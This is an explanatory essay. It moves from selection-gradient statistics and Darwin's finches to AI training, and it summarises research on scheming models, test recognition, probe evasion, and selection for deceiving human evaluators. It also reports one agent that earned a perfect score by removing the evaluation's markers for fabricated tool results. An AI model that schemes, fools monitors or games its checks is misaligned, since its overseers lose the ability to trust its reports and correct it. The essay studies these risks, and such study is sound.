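Traits are easier to study because many organisms share them. If someone tosses 1,000 different coins once each, the share of heads will usually be within about 0.016 of the coins' average bias, although the tosses reveal very little about any one coin. In the same way, biologists can estimate the average survival of light-coloured moths on dark trees from a large sample. If 30% survive, individual moths may still have had different chances of survival, because they differ in many other ways.

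Biologists can sometimes estimate the fitness that goes with a trait they have hardly observed. Sober imagines birds sorted into eleven groups by their number of feathers, with only one bird in the middle group. If survival in the other ten groups follows a straight line, the line gives a reasonable estimate for the middle one. The method needs neighbouring groups to compare, so it won't work for an organism's entire combination of traits.

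### Separating traits that occur together

A trait can be more common among successful organisms without contributing to their success. If tall plants leave more seeds and also tend to have large leaves, large leaves will go with high fitness even if they make no difference. In 1983 Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published what is now the standard way to separate such effects. They divided each organism's fitness by the population average to get its *relative fitness*, and used a regression to estimate how much each trait contributes when the others stay the same:

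$$\beta = P^{-1}s$$

The list $s$ contains the *selection differentials*, which are the covariances of each trait with relative fitness. The matrix $P$ contains the variances and covariances of the traits. The results, $\beta$, are the *selection gradients*.

Suppose that biologists measure height and leaf size in a plant population and rescale both to have a standard deviation of 1. The two traits have a correlation of 0.5, and their differentials are 0.4 and 0.2. Then

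$$\beta = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\ 0.2\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.75}\begin{pmatrix}0.4 - 0.1\\ 0.2 - 0.2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Among plants with leaves of the same size, relative fitness is 0.4 higher for each additional standard deviation of height. Leaf size contributes nothing to fitness, and its differential of 0.2 comes entirely from its correlation of 0.5 with height, since $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$.

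The same calculation can reveal an effect that a simple comparison would miss. If the differentials were 0.3 and 0, the gradients would be 0.4 and −0.2. Plants with large and small leaves would do equally well on average because the harm from large leaves would cancel the benefit of the extra height that came with them.

Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, describes a real case of this kind from a laboratory study by Ulrika Candolin. Males of the water boatman *Sigara falleni*, an aquatic insect, have a broad, clawlike segment called a pala on each front leg. They try to disrupt one another's attempts to mate. When males competed, large bodies increased mating success and large palae reduced it by a similar amount. Large males tended to have large palae, and there was no significant net selection on pala size.

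The regression can separate the effects of only the traits that were measured. If the biologists in the plant example had ignored height, they would have estimated a gradient of 0.2 for leaf size. The environment can also mislead them. Rich soil may give plants both larger leaves and more seeds, and the larger leaves would then appear to cause the extra seeds. Experiments that change a trait directly give better evidence of its effect.

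If two traits always occur together, no statistical method can separate their effects. In the two-trait calculation, 0.75 is $1 - r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the traits. When $r$ is 1, this becomes zero and the equation has no unique solution. Sober points out in *Trait fitness is not a propensity, but fitness variation is* that two traits that always occur together must, by definition, have the same fitness, even if one helps the organism to survive and the other harms it.

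### From form to performance to fitness

Also in 1983, Arnold suggested dividing a trait's effect on fitness into two steps. The first is the trait's effect on *performance*, meaning how well the organism does something such as running or cracking seeds. The second is the effect of performance on survival and reproduction. Biologists can often measure the first step in a laboratory, but to measure the second they need to observe organisms in their natural surroundings.

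If a trait affects fitness only through performances that biologists have measured, its gradient is

$$\beta_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, b_j$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the effect of trait $i$ on performance $j$, and $b_j$ is the effect of that performance on relative fitness. For example, one standard deviation of extra beak depth might improve a bird's seed-cracking by 0.6 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of better seed-cracking might add 0.5 to relative fitness. The beak's gradient would be 0.3. If softer seeds became plentiful, the first number might stay the same while the second fell to zero. An engineer could still say correctly that deep beaks are better for cracking hard seeds, but this would no longer predict which birds survive.

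A trait can also improve one kind of performance and worsen another. In another part of Candolin's study, females preferred males with large palae, which the males shake during courtship. But large palae were a disadvantage in competition with other males. If the two effects were equally strong, males with large and small palae would mate equally often.

### Darwin's finches

The best-known field evidence comes from the medium ground finch on Daphne Major, an island in the Galápagos where Peter and Rosemary Grant began their research in 1973. A drought in 1977 killed about 85% of these finches. The birds ate most of the small, soft seeds, which left mainly large, hard ones that birds with deep beaks could crack more easily. Peter Boag and Peter Grant reported in 1981 that large birds with large beaks were more likely to survive. Average beak depth rose from about 9.4 millimetres before the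 drought to nearly 10 millimetres among the survivors.

Trevor Price and colleagues later applied the regression to this episode. The survivors had deeper and wider beaks, but after accounting for the other traits, they found that selection had favoured narrower beaks. Beaks had become wider on average only because width is correlated with depth and body size.

Selection then reversed direction. Very heavy rain in 1983 produced many small seeds, and when food later became scarce, smaller birds survived better. Lisle Gibbs and Peter Grant reported this in 1987. Deep beaks were still better for cracking hard seeds, but fewer hard seeds were available.

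Even a biologist who knew that a drought was coming would have needed to know about the seeds and the competitors, as well as the beaks, to predict which beaks would do best. By the time of another severe drought in 2003 and 2004, a larger species of finch had established itself on the island, and it ate much of the supply of large seeds. This time the medium ground finches with large beaks died at a higher rate, and the average beak became smaller.

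### How much traits explain in the wild

Selection on the finches was unusually strong. In 2001 Joel Kingsolver and colleagues reviewed 63 studies of wild populations and found a median selection gradient of 0.16, ignoring whether it was positive or negative. An organism one standard deviation above average in a typical trait would have a relative fitness about 0.16 higher or lower than average. The true median is probably lower still, because random error makes weak effects look larger when their direction is ignored.

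A gradient of 0.16 can change a population considerably over many generations, but the trait is a poor predictor of an individual's fitness. Suppose half the animals in a population die before reproducing and the rest all have the same number of offspring. Relative fitness is then either 0 or 2, with a variance of 1. A trait with a gradient of 0.16 that doesn't correlate with any other trait explains $0.16^2$ of this variance, or about 2.6%. Ten such traits would together explain only about a quarter of it.

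Biologists disagree about how often selection changes direction. In 2009, Adam Siepielski and colleagues compared repeated estimates from 89 studies and reported that both the strength and direction of selection often varied from year to year. Michael Morrissey and Jarrod Hadfield argued in 2012 that much of this variation was error in the estimates, and that selection was remarkably consistent once they allowed for it. The finches are still good evidence that reversals happen, because the biologists studying them knew which seeds were available and could see why the advantage changed, but they are weaker evidence that reversals are common.

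Studies of plants mostly compare species. Lourens Poorter and colleagues found in 2008 that, among large trees of 240 species in five tropical American forests, species with denser wood grew more slowly and were less likely to die. Timothy Paine and colleagues then tested whether traits predict growth worldwide, using 27,352 young trees from 278 species. They reported in 2015 that leaf area per unit of mass, wood density and seed mass were related to growth in the expected directions, but together explained only 3.1% of its variation.

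Growth is only one part of fitness, and these results show why it can be misleading. A tree with dense wood grows slowly but tends to live longer. In 2014 Peter Adler and colleagues linked traits to complete life cycles in 222 plant species. Species with large seeds, long-lived leaves or dense wood depended more on survival, while those with the opposite traits depended more on growth and reproduction. The traits indicated fairly well how a species maintains its numbers, but two species with very different traits could be equally successful at it.

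### Selection on traits or on overall fitness

Philosophers also disagree about whether natural selection requires a difference in fitness. On a *fitness-centred* account, it occurs when organisms differ in their overall ability to survive and reproduce, while on a *trait-centred* account, it occurs when differences in some trait cause differences in reproductive success.

Jeler defends the trait-centred account with an example that Sober introduced in 1984. Type A organisms are more vulnerable to disease, and type B organisms are more vulnerable to predators. The two dangers exactly balance, so both types have the same fitness. A fitness-centred account implies that no natural selection occurs, even though disease kills more of type A and predators kill more of type B. On a trait-centred account, selection favours resistance to both dangers, and the effects cancel out.

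The philosopher Marshall Abrams offered a definition of selection that might rescue the fitness-centred account. Under this definition, a population is undergoing selection if its types stay equally common because they are equally fit. Jeler objects that the definition would also apply to traits that make no difference to survival or reproduction, which hardly any biologist would accept.

The water boatman's palae are a harder case for both accounts, because larger palae attract females but also make competition with other males harder. If these opposite effects cancel exactly, changing the size of the palae makes no difference to a male's overall success, and it may seem odd to call palae a cause of it. Jeler therefore requires only that a trait be a *contributing cause*, meaning that changing the trait would change reproductive success if the other pathways stayed fixed. Larger palae would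 increase a male's mating success if they didn't also make competition harder.

This dispute is partly about the word "selection", since both sides can agree about which animals die and why. But the trait-centred description contains information that overall fitness leaves out. If the disease disappeared, type A would begin to spread, and nobody could predict this just from knowing that the two types had been equally fit. Jeler accepts that biologists still need overall fitness to predict how a population will change under present conditions. A list of the traits that selection favours doesn't show which type will become more common unless biologists also know how large each effect is.

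*From Fitness-Centered to Trait-Centered Explanations* (Takacs, Doulcier and Bourrat, 2023) makes a similar case about how multicellular organisms evolved from single-celled ancestors. On an influential view, this happens when fitness passes from the cells to the group. Biologists look for signs that the cells' own growth has declined while the group has become better at surviving and reproducing.

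Takacs and colleagues describe how cells in tidal pools could show the same pattern without forming a new kind of organism. Cells that multiply too quickly use up a pool's resources, and the whole group dies. Slower cells last until the tide returns and carries some of them to new pools, so selection favours slow growth and longer-lasting groups. But if the pools disappeared, the groups would too, and fast-growing cells would take over again. Takacs and colleagues would instead break fitness down into traits such as survival, growth and reproduction rates, and examine how each combination affects cells living alone and cells living in groups.

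## When the comparison with traits and fitness holds and when it fails

We can compare organisms with AI systems by matching traits with internal attributes, environment with conditions of use, and fitness with aggregate performance. A deep beak might correspond to a direction in the activations that tracks whether a statement is true, and a drought to a change in what users ask.

The counterpart of Arnold's intermediate step, performance, is a model's accuracy on each type of task. If changing an internal attribute raises accuracy on type $k$ by $d_k$, and that type makes up a share $w_k$ of the test, the score rises by

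$$\sum_k w_k\, d_k$$

This has the same form as Arnold's formula for a trait's effect on fitness. Suppose the change adds 20 percentage points to accuracy on table questions and affects nothing else. The score rises by 2 points if a tenth of the questions need a table, and by 10 points if half do. These weights depend on whoever designs the test, whereas for finches the environment sets them and biologists have to estimate them by observing which birds survive.

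A trait is most informative about fitness when:

1. biologists can identify it without looking at how successful the organism is;
2. it causes success and doesn't merely accompany it;
3. the environment is stable, or biologists know how changes in it affect the trait's value;
4. few other combinations of traits lead to the same success;
5. the organism doesn't adapt to the measurement.

Beak depth came fairly close to meeting these conditions during the 1977 drought. The internal attributes of AI systems meet some of the conditions better than beak depth did, and others much worse.

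### Deciding what to measure

Biologists who measure the same beak will get nearly the same number, but researchers have no comparably reliable way to list a network's learned parts. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations often share fewer than half their features, and even the tiny XOR network had thousands of incompatible explanations.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, studies small transformers as laboratory organisms and faces the same problem. Dalla Riva writes that there is no unique, theory-independent way to identify a language model's representations from its weights or activations alone. The paper therefore defines them by behaviour, so that two states of the world share a representation if the model predicts the same next words for both in practically every context. This definition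 works well for proving theorems, but because it derives representations from the model's predictions, they can't serve as independent evidence about those predictions.

Some attributes do meet the condition, such as Heidari and colleagues' direction for evaluation awareness, although they had to decide beforehand which concept to look for. Goals are harder still, and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure them objectively.

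### Changing one part at a time

Researchers can test causes much more easily in a network than in a wild animal. They can copy a network, change one quantity, and run both versions on the same million inputs, which avoids Sober's difficulty that an organism lives only once. They can also separate attributes that always occur together by removing one and leaving the other. A regression on observed finches could not do this. The change may damage something else, but researchers can at least make it in several different ways and compare the results.

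Engineers have long done something similar with the designed parts of networks. In an *ablation* experiment, they remove or alter one component and measure how performance changes, much as a geneticist disables a gene. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) collected 935 such experiments from 161 publications and treated the changes in performance as effects on fitness. Of the 568 experiments that removed a whole component, 68% made the network worse, 19% made little difference and 13% improved it.

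Spiro reports that the distribution of these effects resembles the distribution for mutations in organisms such as yeast and fruit flies. The main difference is that only 1% to 6% of the organisms' mutations were beneficial. Spiro interprets the higher figure for AI as a measure of how much better engineers are than blind mutation at finding improvements.

That interpretation is doubtful. Engineers usually remove a component from a finished design to show that it matters, not to improve the design. The figure also depends heavily on how Spiro collected the data. The 140 experiments that Spiro gathered by hand were all removals, and none improved performance. All the improvements came from experiments that an AI model had extracted from papers, and about 17% of the removals in that group helped.

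The resemblance to organisms is also less direct than it seems. For most species, Spiro had access only to published summaries and generated artificial data from them. Spiro acknowledges that any machine built from modules might show a similar pattern, and that software does to some extent, but argues that other parallels make evolution a better explanation. One parallel is that separate research groups invented 14 design features at least three times each. But researchers read one another's papers, so they can borrow ideas in a way that separate species can't.

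The study shows that most components in published designs contribute to performance. Engineers can list those components because they put them there, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model has learned to deceive has no such list.

### Distinctions that training never rewarded

Deep beaks were an advantage only while hard seeds were plentiful relative to soft ones, and a model's internal attributes can similarly suit its training data better than its later use. Dalla Riva gives this idea a precise form. The lowest average prediction error that a model can achieve with a given set of representations is

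$$L = H(Y\mid C, W) + \text{excess}$$

where $Y$ is the next token, $C$ the text so far and $W$ the true state of the world. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even for a predictor that knew both $C$ and $W$. The excess is the cost of treating different states alike, and it is zero exactly when the model merges only states that make no difference in its training texts.

For example, suppose two drugs are equally common in the training texts, which never distinguish them, although only one is safe for children. Treating them alike does not increase a model's training loss. Later, users ask questions where the right next word is "yes" for one drug and "no" for the other. The model's best option is to give each word a probability of one half, for a loss of one bit per question. If it treats the drugs alike in every context, no prompt can make it distinguish them while its weights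 stay fixed.

Dalla Riva also shows that a preference for simple representations tends to remove distinctions that improve training predictions only slightly, which may include rare ones that matter a great deal to safety. In the experiments, the hidden state of the world was the language of a text, and the models learned from translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*. The results matched the theory, including the failures on material outside the training texts. Dalla Riva used tiny models so that every quantity could be calculated exactly, and didn't try to measure these quantities in a commercial model.

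The Grants had to wait for a drought, but evaluators of an AI model can choose the conditions and test the same model in a hundred different environments in an afternoon. They could therefore learn far more about how an attribute's value depends on conditions than biologists know about most traits. They still have to think of the right conditions to test, such as the lava grid with its guardrails removed.

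### Different motives with equal rewards

Just as a cockroach and a zebra can be equally fit, a transformer and a Mamba model can do equally well on a memory task by different methods. It is therefore risky to apply findings from one model to another, or to infer a mechanism from a score, and the risk is greatest when the models have different goals. Someone who understands one particular model can still predict what it will do.

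Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from the fact that reinforcement learning rewards behaviour. A computation inside the model gains influence if it leads to actions that earn reward, whatever else it might lead to later. They consider a coding agent whose reward depends on passing test cases and on a score from a reward model. Three kinds of motive could earn the maximum:

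- A *fitness-seeker* wants reward itself, or the influence over the model's later behaviour that reward brings.
- A *schemer* wants something that it can bring about only after release, such as a world full of paperclips, and earns reward so that its developers will release it.
- A *kludge* is a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests in one situation and pleasing the reward model in another.

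A schemer, a fitness-seeker and a kludge behave identically in training if all three are competent enough. After release, a schemer will probably try to gain power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. A fitness-seeker will more likely keep pursuing whatever resembles reward, and what a kludge does depends on its particular motives.

The motive that developers intended can score lower than any of these. If 5 of every 100 tasks have faulty tests that only an incorrect program can pass, a model that writes correct programs passes 95 tasks, while a model that will do anything to pass passes all 100.

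Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection with Bayesian updating, where the prior is how likely a motive is to arise in the first place. If two motives are equally fit, training doesn't change their relative odds, so the prior determines which is more likely. There is little agreement about the prior. Many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which seems to make schemers more likely, but one reader objected that counting goals is pointless without an account of what neural networks tend to learn. Kludges may have an advantage because a simple habit takes less computation than a plan. Anthropic has proposed thinking of a language model as an author that can simulate many characters, including the assistant. If that is right, the most likely motives may be those that occur together in humanlike characters.

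Equal fitness is also an idealisation, because current models are far from earning the maximum reward and many never try some of the tricks that would earn them more. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, acknowledges that the original account leaves out how an AI's reflection might change its motives, and that such reflection could be the main cause.

The argument shows that behaviour in training can't distinguish these motives, but it doesn't show that examining the network's internals can. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" to describe how an AI's actions depend on its situation, and they don't claim that the network contains a corresponding mechanism. A schemer's motive might be clearly represented in the network, or spread over many computations that no probe detects.

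Different behavioural tests can separate some of the motives. For example, developers could credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeking model will accept, even if it knows that its developers will then retrain it. A schemer and a model with good motives both have a reason to refuse, so the test identifies reward-seekers but doesn't tell schemers from models with good motives, which is the distinction developers would most like to make.

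### Measurements that change the model

Measuring a finch's beak doesn't make it deeper, but a model that recognises a test can change its behaviour during the test, and developers can change later versions in response to the results.

Mallen and Shlegeris think this second process has been neglected. Developers inspect a model before release and train it again if they dislike what they find. This should favour the intended motives, because many bad motives lead to behaviour that earns reward in training but that inspectors reject. But a schemer that understands its situation will try to pass both training and inspection, so repeated inspection may remove clumsy schemers and leave competent ones. Training on examples that closely resemble the tests can also give a model a specific drive to behave well in tests. It can also make the model better at recognising tests, which Mallen and Shlegeris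 believe happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Mallen and Shlegeris expect internal measurements to be harder to fake on purpose than behaviour, because a model can choose its words but probably has much less deliberate control over how its individual computations register on a probe. They add that a measurement can also fail without deliberate faking. If developers keep selecting versions with low scores on a deception probe, they may end up with a model whose activations happen to avoid the probe's direction but whose behaviour is no better. An internal measurement is therefore most trustworthy when nobody has used it to train or choose the model.

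### What selection rewards and what people want

A test score is only a proxy for a model's usefulness or safety, so an evaluator who predicts the score correctly can still be wrong about what matters. A biologist predicting which finches will leave the most descendants doesn't have this problem, because leaving descendants is what fitness means.

In one case, AI fitness has something close to its biological meaning. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) studies models that copy themselves, and in some of its experiments defines fitness as

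$$F = \frac{A^2}{C}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of copying and $C$ the computing cost. This is proportional to the number of viable grandchildren per unit of computing. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% increases $A^2$ by about 11%, so it is worthwhile if it adds less than that to the cost. Selection made the models better at copying themselves. A model could be excellent at this and no use to anyone.

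Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, examines what happens when fitness and usefulness differ. In this model, AI programs design their successors, and a program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people give to its descendants. Harris begins with the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait $z$ changes from one generation to the next:

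$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar{f}},\, z\right) + \text{average change from parent to offspring}$$

Here $f$ is a program's fitness and $\bar{f}$ is the population average. The covariance is the selection differential from Lande and Arnold's regression, and the other term is an average over parents, weighted by fitness. Organisms usually resemble their parents closely, but an AI might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Knowing which traits go with fitness today would then reveal little about the next generation. Fitness need not even rise, because the basic model allows each program to design a less fit one.

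Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value under two further assumptions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which can only produce more copies of itself. Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and a contribution from deceiving human evaluators:

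$$f = f_C + f_D$$

If a program's capability and its tendency to make its work look better than it is vary independently, selection drives both to their maximum. For example, suppose two programs copy themselves faithfully and start out equally common. Each has a fitness of 10 from capability, but one gains an extra 1 from making its work look better than it is. After 50 generations, that program's descendants outnumber the other's by a factor of $1.1^{50}$, or about 117.

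The theorem assumes that deception increases fitness, but doesn't show that it will. If people caught deceptive AIs and cut off their computing power, only undetected deception would increase fitness. The model also leaves out communication between AIs and how AIs might respond to what people do.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective, automated criteria instead of human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the criteria, but deceiving people would no longer give them a specific advantage. This would help with tasks such as proving theorems, where a computer can check the result. It is harder to apply to honesty, and automated checks can also reward concealment. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, describe a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code. One agent earned a perfect score by removing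 the markers that the evaluation used to detect made-up tool results.

Lo and Zhao examine what happens when the measure is wrong by modelling a population that has to adapt after the best behaviour changes. They compare natural selection with two faster processes. In one, individuals learn and pass on what they learned. In the other, they also generate variants of themselves and keep the best. In a simulation, the growth lost to bad behaviour fell to 1% of its initial level after about 145 generations with natural selection, 22 with inherited learning, and 6 when individuals also generated one variant per generation.

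They then give the learning and searching individuals a slightly wrong target. These individuals improve towards that target exactly as fast as before, and generating more variants still speeds them up, but their true performance settles below the best possible level. In the model, the population eventually recovers because some individuals already behave correctly and natural selection depends on real outcomes. But a small error takes a long time to correct. If the best behaviour is to choose one action 60% of the time and the target is 55%, Lo and Zhao's formula implies that reducing the remaining loss by a factor of 100 takes about 450 generations, even after the better individuals have become dominant.

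AI developers can't count on a similar recovery. If they use the mistaken test to decide which models to keep, they may discard the ones that behave correctly.

### Whether evolution is a good guide to training

All these arguments borrow ideas from evolution, and many critics think evolution is a poor guide to how AI training works. Much of the dispute is about a well-known argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that training an AI for one goal may leave it with another, just as evolution optimised people for reproduction, yet people use contraception.

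*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* replies that training a model for a task is more like selective breeding than natural selection, because developers choose what to reward and can change it when they see a problem. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich similarly compare AI development to the domestication of animals, because people with foresight decide which systems to develop further and may favour docile ones even in a fiercely competitive market. They are responding to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that natural selection would give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. Boudry still accepts, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that natural selection can produce selfish software as well as selfish organisms.

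Whether humans have departed from evolution's target is open to interpretation because, as a commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* observes, people have far more children than chance would produce and far fewer than they could. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope objects to a different inference, that AI abilities will jump suddenly because human abilities did. Pope argues that the human jump happened for reasons specific to evolution.

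In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, a pessimistic character concedes that training and natural selection differ but thinks the differences don't affect the lesson. Human evolution is the only known case in which an outer optimisation process produced a general intelligence. This is a reason to take it seriously, but a single case can't show which of its features were essential.

These criticisms weaken predictions about which goals an AI will have. They weaken Mallen and Shlegeris's argument less, because it depends only on the premise that training rewards behaviour. A dog breeder also selects on behaviour. If the breeder keeps only puppies that never bite while anyone is watching, some may be gentle and others may have learned when not to bite. The breeding records will look the same for both.
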